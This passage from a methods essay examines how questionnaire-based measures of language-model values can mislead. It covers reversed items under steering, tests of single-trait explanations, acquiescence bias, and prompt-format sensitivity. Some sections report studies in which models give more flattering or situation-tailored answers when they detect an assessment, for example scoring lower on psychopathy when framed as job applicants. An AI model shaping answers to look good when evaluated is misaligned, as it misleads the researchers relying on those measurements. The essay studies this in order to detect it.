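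Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the experiment on Llama 2 with 36 datasets and seven ways of writing the training prompts. All seven kinds of vector worked on average, but 29% to 43% of the test questions moved the wrong way, depending on the kind. For individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, reports shares of 9.5% to 22.5% even for the six datasets on which steering worked best.

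Sampling noise cannot explain these reversals, because neither group sampled answers. Both groups used *logits*, the raw scores behind a model's token probabilities, and subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the matching answer. This difference equals the logarithm of the odds between the two answers. Running the same prompt again would give the same number, so σ in the reversal formula is zero, and an item with a positive δ could never appear to fall.

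Some of the reversals may be tiny, though. Braun and colleagues counted any drop in the logit difference, and a small drop rarely changes which answer the model prefers.

Tan and colleagues traced part of the problem to the position of the options. They had randomly assigned the labels A and B to the matching answers, so the vector should not have favoured either letter. But steering worked better when the matching answer was B on the dataset about accepting changes to one's goals, and when it was A on another dataset. Questions answered with "Yes" or "No" had a similar bias.

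A hypothetical example shows how a bias like this creates reversals. Suppose a vector adds 1 to the log-odds of the matching answer and 1.5 to the log-odds of whichever answer is labeled A. The matching answer's log-odds then rise by 2.5 when it is A and fall by 0.5 when it is B. If the matching answer is A on half of the questions, the average effect is still +1, but the other half of the questions move the wrong way.

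Comparing each item's answers before and after the intervention would remove a constant preference for option A, but here the intervention adds the preference. In the invented calculation, asking every question with the options in both orders and averaging the two changes would give +1 for each question, and the reversals would disappear. Real data would be less tidy. Option position and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation between questions on some of the datasets, but little on others.

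Braun and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. The more closely the differences averaged into a steering vector align, the more the average resembles each of them, and the more questions it works for. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals on datasets whose differences were better aligned, and on datasets where the activations for matching and non-matching answers were further apart along the vector. These are correlations across 36 datasets in one model, so they are better evidence of where steering will fail than of why.

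Braun concludes that a single direction is often a bad approximation of a behaviour. Poor training prompts could also be the cause, but all seven kinds of prompt gave similar results overall, which counts against that explanation. Mostly the same datasets were hard to steer with each kind of prompt, but the questions that moved the wrong way often differed. For some pairs of prompt types, the effects on individual questions were negatively correlated. A researcher who deleted the questions that reversed under one vector would probably find new reversals under the next.

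Han and colleagues steered a model towards universalism and reported a higher average score for that value. The steering experiments show that an average can rise while a third of the answers move the other way. It is unclear how common this is in current models, since Llama 2 came out in 2023. Choosing between two options also differs from rating a statement from 1 to 6. But Tan and colleagues found that datasets that were easy to steer in one of their models also tended to be easy to steer in the other (a correlation of 0.77), so the questions seem to matter a lot. They suggest that a model may treat what researchers consider one behaviour as several separate ones.

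### What a change in one trait does to each item

A value scale could have the same problem. Averaging eight items into one score makes most sense if a single trait lies behind them all. In the standard model of this kind,

answer to item i = λᵢ × trait + error

where λᵢ is the item's *loading*, the strength with which its answer depends on the trait. The error averages zero at every level of the trait. The model leaves out each item's starting level, which cancels when we look at changes.

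VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, worked out what follows if an intervention affects the answers only through the trait. Write Δᵢ for the change in the average answer to item i. Then for every pair of items i and j,

Δᵢ / λᵢ = Δⱼ / λⱼ

In other words, the changes must be proportional to the loadings. The proof takes two lines:

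average answer to item i = λᵢ × average trait, both before and after the intervention

Δᵢ = λᵢ × change in the average trait

The first line holds because the intervention affects the answer only through the trait and the errors average zero. Subtracting "before" from "after" gives the second line. Dividing it by λᵢ leaves the change in the trait, which is the same for every item. Nobody can observe the trait directly, but anyone with the item answers and the loadings can check whether the ratios match across items.

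On a properly keyed scale, every item has a positive loading once the researcher has flipped the reverse-keyed items, so a rise in the trait must raise every item. An item that persistently moves against the overall score therefore contradicts the one-trait explanation, whatever the exact loadings are.

Pattern C also contradicts the single-trait explanation, even though no item fell. The two statements about farm animals rose by 2 points and the other six did not move. No set of positive loadings can explain both results, because a rise in the trait would have raised the other six at least a little, and without a rise the farm-animal items would not have moved.

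Pattern A, in which every item rises by 0.5, fits the one-trait explanation if all eight loadings are equal. But if the first four items load three times as strongly as the last four, a change in the trait that raises the scale score by 0.5 would raise the first four by 0.75 and the last four by 0.25. An equal rise on all eight would then be evidence that the trait was not the only thing that changed, even though every item moved in the expected direction.

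Unequal loadings also make chance reversals more likely on some items than on others. With twenty runs, an item with a true shift of 0.25 has a 16% chance of appearing to fall, compared with about 0.2% for an item with a true shift of 0.75. A reversal on one of the strongest items is therefore much more worrying than one on a weak item.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied their test to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a widely used questionnaire with five items rated from 1 to 7. Their theorem covers anything related to the answers only through the trait, including later events, so they looked at deaths over the next four years among 12,135 older Americans. If a single trait caused all the answers, the gap on each item between survivors and those who died should have been proportional to that item's loading. The gaps were not proportional, and the probability of a departure that large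 by chance was about one in 90 billion.

In an earlier analysis of the same survey, higher satisfaction on four of the five items was associated with a 15% to 28% lower risk of death. The fifth item, about whether people would change anything if they could live their lives again, had almost no association with survival.

This scale is excellent by conventional standards, since people's answers to its items correlate strongly and a single factor explains much of the variation. So correlation between items in a survey is not good evidence that an intervention will move them together. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt add that their result does not make it a bad scale, since its average can still usefully summarize several aspects of satisfaction.

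Some data do fit a single underlying trait. Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, reanalysed an experiment in which door-to-door canvassers talked with people about immigrants. One outcome scale measured attitudes to immigrants and the other measured views on immigration policy. The full version of the conversation raised the first by 0.42 and the second by 0.69, a ratio of 1.65. People's attitudes before the experiment also predicted both outcomes, with a ratio of 1.55. If a single trait is behind both scales, both ratios estimate the relative size of the two loadings. They are close, and a formal test found no sign of a conflict (p = 0.98). The test was fairly easy to pass, however, because there were only two scales and a shorter version of the conversation had little effect on either.

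### Real effects that are uneven

Exact proportionality is a lot to ask. Halpin and Gilbert (2024), in *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome*, cite a reanalysis of 46 randomised trials in education, economics and health. On 46 of the 73 outcome measures, the effect varied significantly between items. Halpin and Gilbert therefore add a term to the equation:

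Δᵢ = λᵢ × change in the trait + cᵢ

The *item-specific effect* cᵢ is any effect the intervention has on item i other than through the trait. Only the effect through the trait would carry over to a new questionnaire about the same trait.

Antidepressants are an example of a treatment that works on average but has very uneven effects. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2024) combines 24 trials with 5,313 patients. The trials compared SSRIs, a common class of antidepressant, with a placebo and measured depression after six weeks on a 17-item scale. The statistical model gives each item its own treatment effect, drawn from a normal distribution around the average, and estimates that distribution's width.

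The average effect was −0.20 on the log-odds scale, meaning fewer or milder symptoms. The standard deviation of the item effects was 0.18, almost as large as the average. Allowing for this variation nearly doubled the standard error of the average effect, which is equivalent to losing three quarters of the patients. For a new item about some other symptom of depression, the 95% prediction interval ran from −0.58 to +0.17. If the item effects are normally distributed, about 13% of such items, or about two on a 17-item scale, would get worse under a treatment that helps overall.

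Gilbert and colleagues point to side effects as one reason. SSRIs can cause insomnia, loss of appetite, stomach complaints and sexual problems, and the depression scale has items about all of these. A patient's mood can improve while their sleep gets worse. The drugs had a much larger effect on a subscale of six core symptoms, such as low mood and guilt (−0.38), than on the other eleven items (−0.11). The difference between these two groups accounted for half of the variation in item effects. Psychiatrists put the subscale together well before SSRIs came to market, so they could not have chosen its items to make the drugs look more effective.

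A persistent reversal is therefore compatible with a real change in the trait, provided that something else pushed the item down. A side effect of fine-tuning could also do this. In pattern D, two of the three items that fell mention money, one about paying more for food and the other about wasting money on injured wild animals. Perhaps the training text made the model care more about both animals and costs. A researcher can check this by asking separate questions about spending unrelated to animals and about animals with no mention of spending. Without that check, the explanation is only a guess made to fit three scores, and it doesn't obviously account for the third item, about room to move.

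The standard deviation of the item effects is 0.9 times their average for the antidepressants, 1.9 times in pattern C and 2.8 times in pattern D. The comparison is rough because the scales differ, but both invented patterns are far more uneven than the antidepressant effects, which are already considered very uneven.

Researchers have to subtract sampling noise before making this comparison. Noise adds 2σ²/n to the variance of the observed changes. With one run before and one after, that would be 1.28, or two thirds of the variance in pattern D. With twenty runs before and twenty after, it would be 0.06, which hardly matters.

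### Whether the result depends on the questionnaire

Uneven effects are most harmful when they distort the average. Education researchers have long disputed this issue because interventions look better on tests written by their own evaluators. Halpin and Gilbert cite two reviews, one of mathematics teaching and one of science teaching, in which effects were 0.30 and 0.27 standard deviations larger on such tests than on independent ones. One suspected reason is that the evaluators' tests include material that only the treated pupils had seen. Research on language models carries the same risk whenever training examples and test items come from the same set of statements, as they did when Nie and colleagues trained models to give low ratings.

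Halpin and Gilbert test for distortion by estimating the change in the trait twice. One estimate is the ordinary average over all items. The other gives little weight to items that disagree with the rest, and it converges on the true change as long as fewer than half of the items have item-specific effects. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the ordinary average depends on which items were used.

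The median of the item changes is a crude substitute for the second estimate when the loadings are equal. In pattern A, the mean and the median are both 0.5. In pattern C, the mean is 0.5 but the median is 0, because two items produced the whole rise. In pattern D, the median is 0.75, which is not far from the mean given how much the changes vary, because the upward and downward deviations partly cancel. A small gap between the two estimates therefore does not guarantee that the items agree.

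In Pattern B, the second estimate, the median, is further from the truth than the mean. Six items rose by 1 and two fell by 1, so the median is 1. The six rose only because the model agreed more with everything, so most of the items share the same error. The gap between the median and the mean is still a useful sign of a problem, but it doesn't show which estimate is more accurate.

When Halpin and Gilbert applied their test to 34 datasets from 22 education trials, accounting for item-specific effects substantially reduced the advantage of tests written by the evaluators. Gilbert and Soland (2024) found the same tendency in 45 effect sizes from 30 studies, where accounting for how the effects varied across items reduced the advantage from 0.24 to 0.15 standard deviations. Reported effects also tended to be larger when they varied more across items. A large rise in a score therefore deserves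 extra suspicion when the changes vary widely across items.

Dropping the items that fell doesn't solve the problem. If a researcher removed the three falling items from pattern D, the average rise would go from 0.5 to 1.4, but only because the researcher chose which items to drop after seeing the results.

### Loadings for a single model

Checking proportionality normally requires loadings, and estimating loadings requires many respondents who differ in the trait. One unchanged model cannot provide them. Researchers could use loadings from a human sample, but this assumes that the items correlate in a model as they do in people. They could also estimate loadings from different models or personas, but the items that best distinguish personas are not necessarily the ones whose scores change most with training.

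This objection is weaker than it looks. Persistent reversals and pattern C contradict a one-trait explanation for any positive loadings, so there is no need to estimate them. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt also devised a second test that uses no loadings at all, as long as there are at least three conditions to compare. If everything works through one trait, the change in item i under condition z must have the form

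Δᵢ(z) = αᵢ × β(z)

where αᵢ depends only on the item and β(z) only on the condition. The item changes under one intervention must then be a constant multiple of the changes under another. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt used this test on the life-satisfaction data by dividing people into four groups according to whether they had died and how much they had exercised. It rejected the one-trait explanation just as firmly.

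For a language model, the three conditions could be the original model, a copy fine-tuned on text about farming, and a copy fine-tuned on text about wildlife rescue. Suppose the farming text raises scores on items 1 and 2, while the wildlife text raises scores on items 5 and 8. The two sets of changes are not proportional, so a single trait cannot explain both.

Two doses of the same training would be a bad choice here. A weaker version of pattern C might raise the two farm items by 1 point instead of 2 and leave the others unchanged. Every change would be half as large, so the model would pass the test even though only its answers about farm animals had moved. Relatedly, Fu and Green recommend estimating the loadings both from the intervention and from other information, and treating a disagreement as a sign that an assumption has failed.

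A researcher can easily draw thousands of answers from a model, and with that much data even a trivial departure from proportionality becomes statistically significant. The spread of the item effects relative to their average is then more informative than the p-value.

### Items with no room to move

The one-trait model also assumes that an answer rises steadily with the trait, which cannot be true near the end of a rating scale. An item that starts at 4.9 out of 5 can rise by only 0.1. If six items start near 5 and two start at 3, a real change in the trait could look like pattern C. In the invented example, all eight items started at 3.0, so this cannot explain why six did not move. But the two farm items reached 5, so the scale may understate how much they changed.

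Log-odds partly solve this problem. Suppose the probability that a model agrees with one statement rises from 50% to 73%, and with another from 95% to 98%. The first rise looks much larger, but both are increases of about 1 in log-odds. Researchers with access to a model's token probabilities can convert these to log-odds directly. Fu and Green instead recommend combining several coarse items into a finer scale and using pilot tests to find items whose answers do not cluster at either end.

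Ceilings and floors can hide or shrink a change, but they cannot reverse it if the expected answer to each item never falls as the trait increases. This holds however curved the relationship is. A persistent reversal is therefore stronger evidence than a failure of proportionality. The main caveat is an item that starts at exactly 5 in every run. Its score cannot rise, so a slight fall may only mean that the answers have become a little more variable.

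### Narrow but real changes

A model's disposition may have changed even if we reject a one-trait explanation. In pattern C, the model may now care much more about farm animals but no more than before about fish or cosmetics testing. "The model became more concerned about animals" would be the wrong description, but its disposition would still have changed, and the change could show up in its behaviour when someone asks it to plan a farm.

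The theorem has a version for several traits. With one trait for farm animals, another for all other animals, and known loadings, the eight item changes have to fit two numbers, so the data can still contradict the explanation. But each added trait makes the explanation easier to fit, and eight traits would fit any result on eight items. A researcher who proposes a farm-animal trait after seeing pattern C has explained the two rises without testing the explanation.

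To test whether the model's answers about farm animals have changed in general, the researcher could write ten more statements, on subjects such as transport, slaughter and the separation of calves from their mothers, and give them to the model before and after fine-tuning. If the scores on most of the new statements rise, the change is general. If only the scores on the original two rise, the model has probably learned how to answer those two.

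## Agreement regardless of what the item says

In pattern B of the invented example, the model agrees more with all eight statements, so its scores fall only on the two reverse-keyed items. Without these two items, the response bias would look exactly like greater concern for animals.

The psychologist Rensis Likert, after whom agree-disagree scales are named, wanted half of a scale's items to express the opposite attitude (Elek, Cígler and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items*). Someone with a strong attitude should then agree with only half of the items, so someone who agrees with everything stands out.

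### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer and colleagues turn this idea into a model of a single answer:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the answer before any flipping, and m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5). The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait is θ, the response bias is b, and ε is noise that differs from item to item. The respondent tends to agree if b is positive and to disagree if b is negative.

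Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. The average answers to the forward-keyed items (F) and to the reverse-keyed items (R) are then

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. Subtracting the second equation from the first therefore eliminates the bias, and adding them eliminates the trait:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

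b = (F + R)/2 − m

Before the intervention, both averages on the invented scale, F and R, are 3, so the trait θ is 3 and the bias b is 0. In pattern A, F rises to 3.5 and R falls to 2.5, so θ rises to 3.5 and b stays at 0. In pattern B, both averages rise to 4. Half their difference is still zero, so θ stays at 3, but b rises to 1.

| Invented pattern | F after | R after (unflipped) | Change in trait | Change in bias |
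|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Every item shifts equally | 3.5 | 2.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| B. More agreement with everything | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| C. Only the farm items rise | 3.67 | 3.0 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| D. Items move in both directions | 3.5 | 2.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

The method separates A from B but gives D the same result as A, because the ups and downs in pattern D cancel within each kind of item. It also finds some bias in pattern C, even though the model has not become more agreeable. Both farm items are forward-keyed, so their rise raises F without changing R. Someone who looked only at the two estimates would miss both problems.

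The same equations explain why the scale score rises in pattern B. If p is the share of reverse-keyed items, then

scale score = θ + (1 − 2p) × b

On the invented scale, p is 0.25, so half of any bias ends up in the score. Pattern B would have raised the score by one point if no items were reverse-keyed, and would not have raised it if four items were reverse-keyed and four were not.

However, balancing a scale doesn't remove the tendency to agree from the answers to individual items. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* examined a personality questionnaire with equal numbers of items where agreeing raises the score and items where agreeing lowers it. The tendency cancelled out of the scale scores, but the statistical model still had to include it to explain the item answers.

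If only the reverse-keyed items fall, the trait may still have changed. Suppose an intervention raises the trait by 0.5 and the bias by 1. The scored answers to forward-keyed items will rise by 1.5, and those to reverse-keyed items will fall by 0.5. Half the difference between F and R will recover the 0.5 change in the trait.

With twenty runs before and twenty after, and the noise assumed earlier (a standard deviation of 0.8 for single answers), each of the two estimated changes has a standard error of about 0.10, which is too small for sampling noise to explain the bias in pattern B. But items 7 and 8 make up half of each estimate, so each counts three times as much as a forward-keyed item. If either is badly worded, both estimates will be wrong.

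### Differences between 56 models

Meyer and colleagues applied their model to 56 chat models, 46 of them open and 10 proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.2. Of the 29 instruments they used, five were the scales of a 300-item personality inventory and 24 were questionnaires and tasks about taking risks. Thousands of people had already completed the same instruments.

They first checked how F and R vary together across respondents. If θ and b are independent,

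Cov(F, R) = variance of b − variance of θ

F and R correlate negatively when respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively when they differ mainly in how readily they agree. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models. The other four traits showed the same contrast.

If ρ is this correlation, bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation between respondents. For neuroticism, that share was 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the five traits, it ranged from 9% to 16% for people and from 81% to 90% for models.

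Five of the models gave the same answer to every item of the personality inventory. Leaving them out lowered the correlations somewhat, to between +0.55 and +0.74. Larger open models were only slightly less biased than small ones. The proprietary models had about half the average bias of the open models, but still more than twice that of the average person.

### Why high consistency can be a warning

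Researchers who want to show that a questionnaire works on language models often report *Cronbach's alpha*, the most common estimate of a scale's reliability. Alpha is high when respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others. For k items with an average correlation of r between pairs, after flipping,

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Psychologists usually consider 0.7 adequate. But the items can go together because they measure the same trait or because some respondents agree with everything.

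A hypothetical example shows how large the problem can be. In one group of respondents, the trait accounts for 60% of the variance of a single answer, bias for 10% and noise for 30%. In another group, the trait accounts for 10%, bias for 60% and noise for 30%. On ten forward-keyed items, any two answers correlate at 0.7 and alpha is 0.96 in both groups.

If five of the ten items are reverse-keyed, bias raises scores on the forward-keyed items and lowers the flipped scores on the reverse-keyed ones. A forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item therefore correlate 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 in the first group and 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 in the second. Alpha is now 0.93 in the first group and 0.26 in the second.

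The real data look much like this. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, Meyer and colleagues found alphas of 0.85 to 0.96 for the models. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items was close to zero, and alpha was sometimes negative. Across the 29 instruments, items correlated less with each other on average as the share of reverse-keyed items rose, and this relationship was much stronger in the models (r = −0.95) than in people (r = −0.41).

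The models were also more consistent than people on the mostly forward-keyed instruments. So if a questionnaire with no reverse-keyed items has a higher alpha among models than among people, this is probably because the models differ from one another in how readily they agree. A high alpha on a balanced scale is much better evidence, since a strong tendency to agree would lower it.

### From many models to one

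The figure of 81% to 90% describes differences between models, not how much of the change bias causes when someone fine-tunes a single model. If a model's bias is 0.8 both before and after fine-tuning, it cancels in the comparison, and the whole change in score has some other cause. Bias can be mistaken for a change in values only if the bias itself changes. The study tested each model once, in its default state, so it did not measure any such change.

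It also covered personality and risk but not values, and it ran the models at temperature zero, so each item got a single answer. Meyer and colleagues consider it implausible that random sampling would change their results much. That seems right for effects of this size, but they did not test it.

A researcher who subtracts a model's bias from its score has to measure both on the same questionnaire. In this study, a model's bias was fairly stable within one inventory but less so between questionnaires and tasks, and it was considerably larger on the risk instruments than on the personality scales.

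*Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026), which shares an author with the study, is evidence that models have more than biases, though the study could easily be read as showing otherwise. Kriegmair and Wulff asked ten open models to rate more than 100,000 words on properties such as morality and concreteness, five times each at temperature 1. They split the variation in the ratings into what the models share, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, its particular reactions to particular words, and noise. The particular reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, far more than chance would produce. A model's unusual ratings on one property also helped predict its unusual ratings on others.

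So models do differ in how they respond to content. But bias is harder to separate from content here than with a questionnaire, because word ratings have no reverse-keyed versions. If a model really judges everything more harshly than other models, this method will count its harshness as bias.

### Earlier findings

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that older models often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. They defined *agree bias* as the average scored answer to forward-keyed items minus the average scored answer to reverse-keyed items, which in the notation above is (θ + b) − (θ − b) = 2b. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The average for about a million people was close to zero, though about one person in nine had a higher value than GPT-4.

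Two years later, however, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* reported that agree-or-disagree questions in English produced more rejections than neutral ones. The study asked five models about legal texts, first with a neutral choice between two options and then in forms such as "Do you agree that this is a definition?" In English, GPT-4o chose the second option 1,265 times in the neutral version but answered "no" 2,145 times when the question required yes or no. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

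The paper's English results fit better with a tendency to reject the statement, however the question is put, than with its conclusion that the models were biased towards the word "no", whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing. When the question was "Do you disagree that…?", GPT-4o answered "no" 1,476 times, which the paper counts as an increase over 1,265. But "no" to that question means choosing the first option, which GPT-4o did 2,129 times in the neutral version. Compared with that figure, which is the correct baseline, GPT-4o said "no" less often, and the same is true of the other four models when compared with their own baselines.

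More recent work suggests that the bias does not always go in the same direction. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found strong preferences for "yes" in some current models and for "no" in others. Meyer and colleagues also found biases in both directions, so they doubt that training models to please users is the main cause.

*Calibration* can often remove a standing preference of this kind by estimating it from a question without content and correcting for it. Calibration does not help if the intervention itself is better at moving the model towards one answer than another, and Tan and colleagues warn that it would not fix the uneven steering they found.

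### Misread reversals

A model could also produce pattern B by misreading the reverse-keyed items. If it overlooks the "not" in "I do not worry", it answers as if the item were forward-keyed. R is then θ instead of 2m − θ, and the two formulas give

estimated trait = m + (θ − θ)/2 = m

estimated bias = (θ + θ)/2 − m = θ − m

If a model's concern for animals really rises by one point but the model misreads both reverse-keyed items, the estimated trait doesn't change and the estimated bias rises by 1, as in pattern B. The researcher would then mistake a real change in values for a tendency to agree regardless of what the items say.

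People's answers have the same ambiguity. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* (Nieto, Garrido and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone whose true score on a ten-item scale is 36 out of 40. Misreading the five reverse-keyed items lowers the observed score to 25, while agreeing with them out of habit lowers it to 26, and the answers are nearly the same in both cases. In the paper's simulations, adding a term for such effects to the statistical model made it fit the data much better but did not bring its estimates closer to people's true scores. An estimate of b is therefore more useful for detecting a problem than for correcting a score.

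There is good evidence that negation is not the main cause in language models. When Meyer and colleagues repeated their analysis using only reverse-keyed items without a negation, such as "I keep my cool", the correlations between F and R changed by at most 0.08. A questionnaire on impulsiveness with a negation in only one of its 30 items also fitted the general pattern.

A model's bias tended to keep the same direction and size across the personality inventory's scales, as we would expect from a general habit of agreeing or disagreeing. If models instead reacted to an item's topic and ignored its direction, whether or not the item contained a "not", the apparent bias would vary with the trait. A model that described itself as kind and calm would seem to agree too much on the agreeableness scale and too little on the neuroticism scale.

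Neither of the reverse-keyed items in the invented example contains a "not", but a model could still misjudge "Animal pain matters only when it affects people." A researcher can distinguish this from a general increase in agreement by having the model rate statements on many unrelated topics, such as city planning and breakfast, before and after the intervention. If agreement with those statements also rises by about a point, the model has become more inclined to agree in general. If it doesn't, the researcher needs to examine the two reverse-keyed items more closely.

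Some psychologists would drop reverse-keyed items. *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* argues that they don't stop anyone from agreeing with everything, and that they leave the researcher with a respondent who claims to be both tired and fit. They also make it easier for people to miss a negation. *Measuring single constructs by single items* points out that they cancel bias completely only if both kinds of item attract it equally, which is improbable. But contradictory answers are useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a model's values changed, because a scale without reverse-keyed items would have shown only a higher score.

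### Rejecting both opposites

Two answers that look contradictory can also be sensible. Someone of average height will disagree with both "I am tall" and "I am short". Elek and colleagues use this example to argue that psychologists are too quick to blame respondents for inconsistency. If the person answers 2 to both statements on a 1-to-5 scale, the estimated trait is 3, which is correct, but the estimated bias is −1, even though the person has no tendency to disagree.

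A model with moderate views could likewise reject both "The suffering of farm animals matters a great deal" and "Animal pain matters only when it affects people". If fine-tuning made an opinionated model more moderate, that alone could lower its estimated bias.

The wording of the reversal matters. "I am not tall" is true whenever "I am tall" is false, so nobody can sensibly reject both, but a careless reader may miss the "not". "I am short" avoids the negation, but people of average height can sensibly reject both it and "I am tall". Elek and colleagues say that their linguistic explanation still needs empirical tests. Until then, it seems prudent to include both kinds of reversal and check whether they give the same estimate of b.

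### Answers that make a good impression

*Social desirability* is the tendency to give the answer that makes a good impression. It is the most serious gap in this method, because the flattering answer depends on what the item says. A respondent who wants to appear kind agrees that farm animals' suffering matters and disagrees that helping injured animals is a waste of money. If this adds an amount s to the apparent trait, then

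F = θ + s + b

R = 2m − θ − s + b

Half the difference between F and R now gives θ + s, and the estimate of b stays the same. We would expect Pattern A, with its trait change of 0.5 and no bias, from a model that has only become more likely to choose answers that make it look good.

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found this effect by varying how many personality questions they asked at once. With one question per prompt, GPT-4 scored 2.87 on neuroticism. With twenty, which made it obvious that this was a personality test, it scored 2.02, and its scores on the four more flattering traits rose by 0.73 to 0.96. Rewording every item in reverse roughly halved the shift. Alpha was above 0.8 for each scale, so measuring internal consistency did not reveal the problem.

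Newer models react to much subtler cues. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including Grok 4.3 and Mistral Large 3, on three unpleasant traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for personal gain), narcissism and psychopathy. They used about 1,000 situations per trait, each with two answers typical of someone high in the trait and two typical of someone low in it. The answers were in random order, so a preference for a particular letter or position could not explain a large shift.

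In one condition, the prompt said only that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them. In another, the prompt said the model was taking a psychological assessment for a job at a treatment centre, but did not ask it to make a good impression. Most models nevertheless scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism in the job condition, and all seven scored lower on psychopathy.

Popa and colleagues then told the models to present themselves as ruthless strategists for a leadership position. Machiavellianism and narcissism scores rose by more than 70 percentage points in most models.

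They also compared answers to the same item across situations, counting how many switched towards the trait and how many switched away from it. For Machiavellianism and narcissism, the switches mostly went in the direction the situation rewarded. The scores depended on a few sentences about who was asking and why, whereas a disposition is stable across situations. A researcher who saw only the item changes could mistake them for a change in disposition.

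Catching this requires a different kind of question. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models play 50 invented personas, once with instructions to answer honestly and once to make the best possible impression. When the models rated 60 statements one at a time, the instruction to impress significantly improved every model's scores on all five personality traits.

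The researchers then arranged the same statements in 30 pairs. The two statements in each pair described different traits but were equally flattering, and the model had to say which was more accurate. Only 4 of the 45 comparisons were still significant. The pairs recovered the personas' assigned personalities somewhat less well, perhaps partly because they yielded half as many answers.

For the invented scale, a researcher could pair each statement about animals with an equally admirable one about something else, such as honesty or generosity, and vary which comes first. A model that only endorses whatever sounds admirable should not start choosing the animal statements more often after fine-tuning. The main drawback is that the pairs would show no change if fine-tuning made the model care more about animals, honesty and generosity alike.

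As an easier check, the researcher can run a control by telling the original model to make the best possible impression, giving it the eight items, and comparing the changes in its scores with those after fine-tuning. If every item again rises by about half a point, the fine-tuned model may have learned only which answers people admire.

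## Contradictions between wordings, related items and answer formats

In the invented example, each statement has one wording, and the model always rates it from 1 to 5. A disposition should also show in the model's answers when a researcher rewords a statement, asks about something closely related, or has the model choose between two options instead of rating them.

There are four kinds of consistency to check. A model can give the same answer to paraphrases of an item, take the same side on different items about a topic, and express the same preference whether it rates, chooses or writes. Its values can also be coherent, which means that it doesn't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and that values that tend to occur together in people also occur together in the model.

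### The same question in other words

A model with a stable view should give the same answer when only the wording changes. The *mismatch rate* is the share of answer pairs that disagree. Suppose a researcher asks in five different ways whether the suffering of farm animals matters a great deal, and the model says yes four times and no once. Four of the ten possible pairs disagree, so the mismatch rate is 40%.

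This index ignores how close each decision was. If the probability of "yes" falls from 90% to 60%, the most probable answer is still "yes" and the mismatch rate is zero. If it falls from 55% to 45%, the answer flips even though the model has barely changed. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* instead compares the two probability distributions, P and Q:

JS = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

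The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. A fall from 90% to 60% gives a divergence of 0.09, while a fall from 55% to 45% gives 0.007.

Shen and colleagues used both measures on 206 questions from the World Values Survey. They varied the instructions, the order of the answer options and the labels on them. Models often changed their answers, whichever way the researchers extracted them, although larger models did so less. Models that were sensitive to the instructions also tended to be sensitive to the options. Averaging over several prompts did not remove the models' preference for certain options.

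Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal how sensitive a model is to changes in the prompt. Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, gave four small models the PVQ ten times. Mistral-7B never changed an answer in the ten runs, but after minor changes to the prompt it kept only 20.5% of its original answers, when picking one of the six options at random would have kept about 17%.

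Another of the four, GLM4-9B, changed its answer to every item at least once in ten attempts. This measure makes a model seem less consistent than it is, since one that gives its usual answer to an item 90% of the time has a 65% chance of deviating at least once in ten attempts.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared shifts caused by answer format with differences between countries. They gave survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the options in ascending or descending order, and asked for either an option's label or its full text. These format changes often moved a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

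The half-point rise in the invented example equals 0.125 on the same scale. So if a researcher listed the options from "strongly disagree" upwards before fine-tuning and from "strongly agree" downwards afterwards, an unchanged model could produce a rise of that size. Using one layout throughout avoids this mistake but shows only that the answers changed in that layout. A better method is to use both layouts before and after fine-tuning and check that the score rises in each.

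### Related questions

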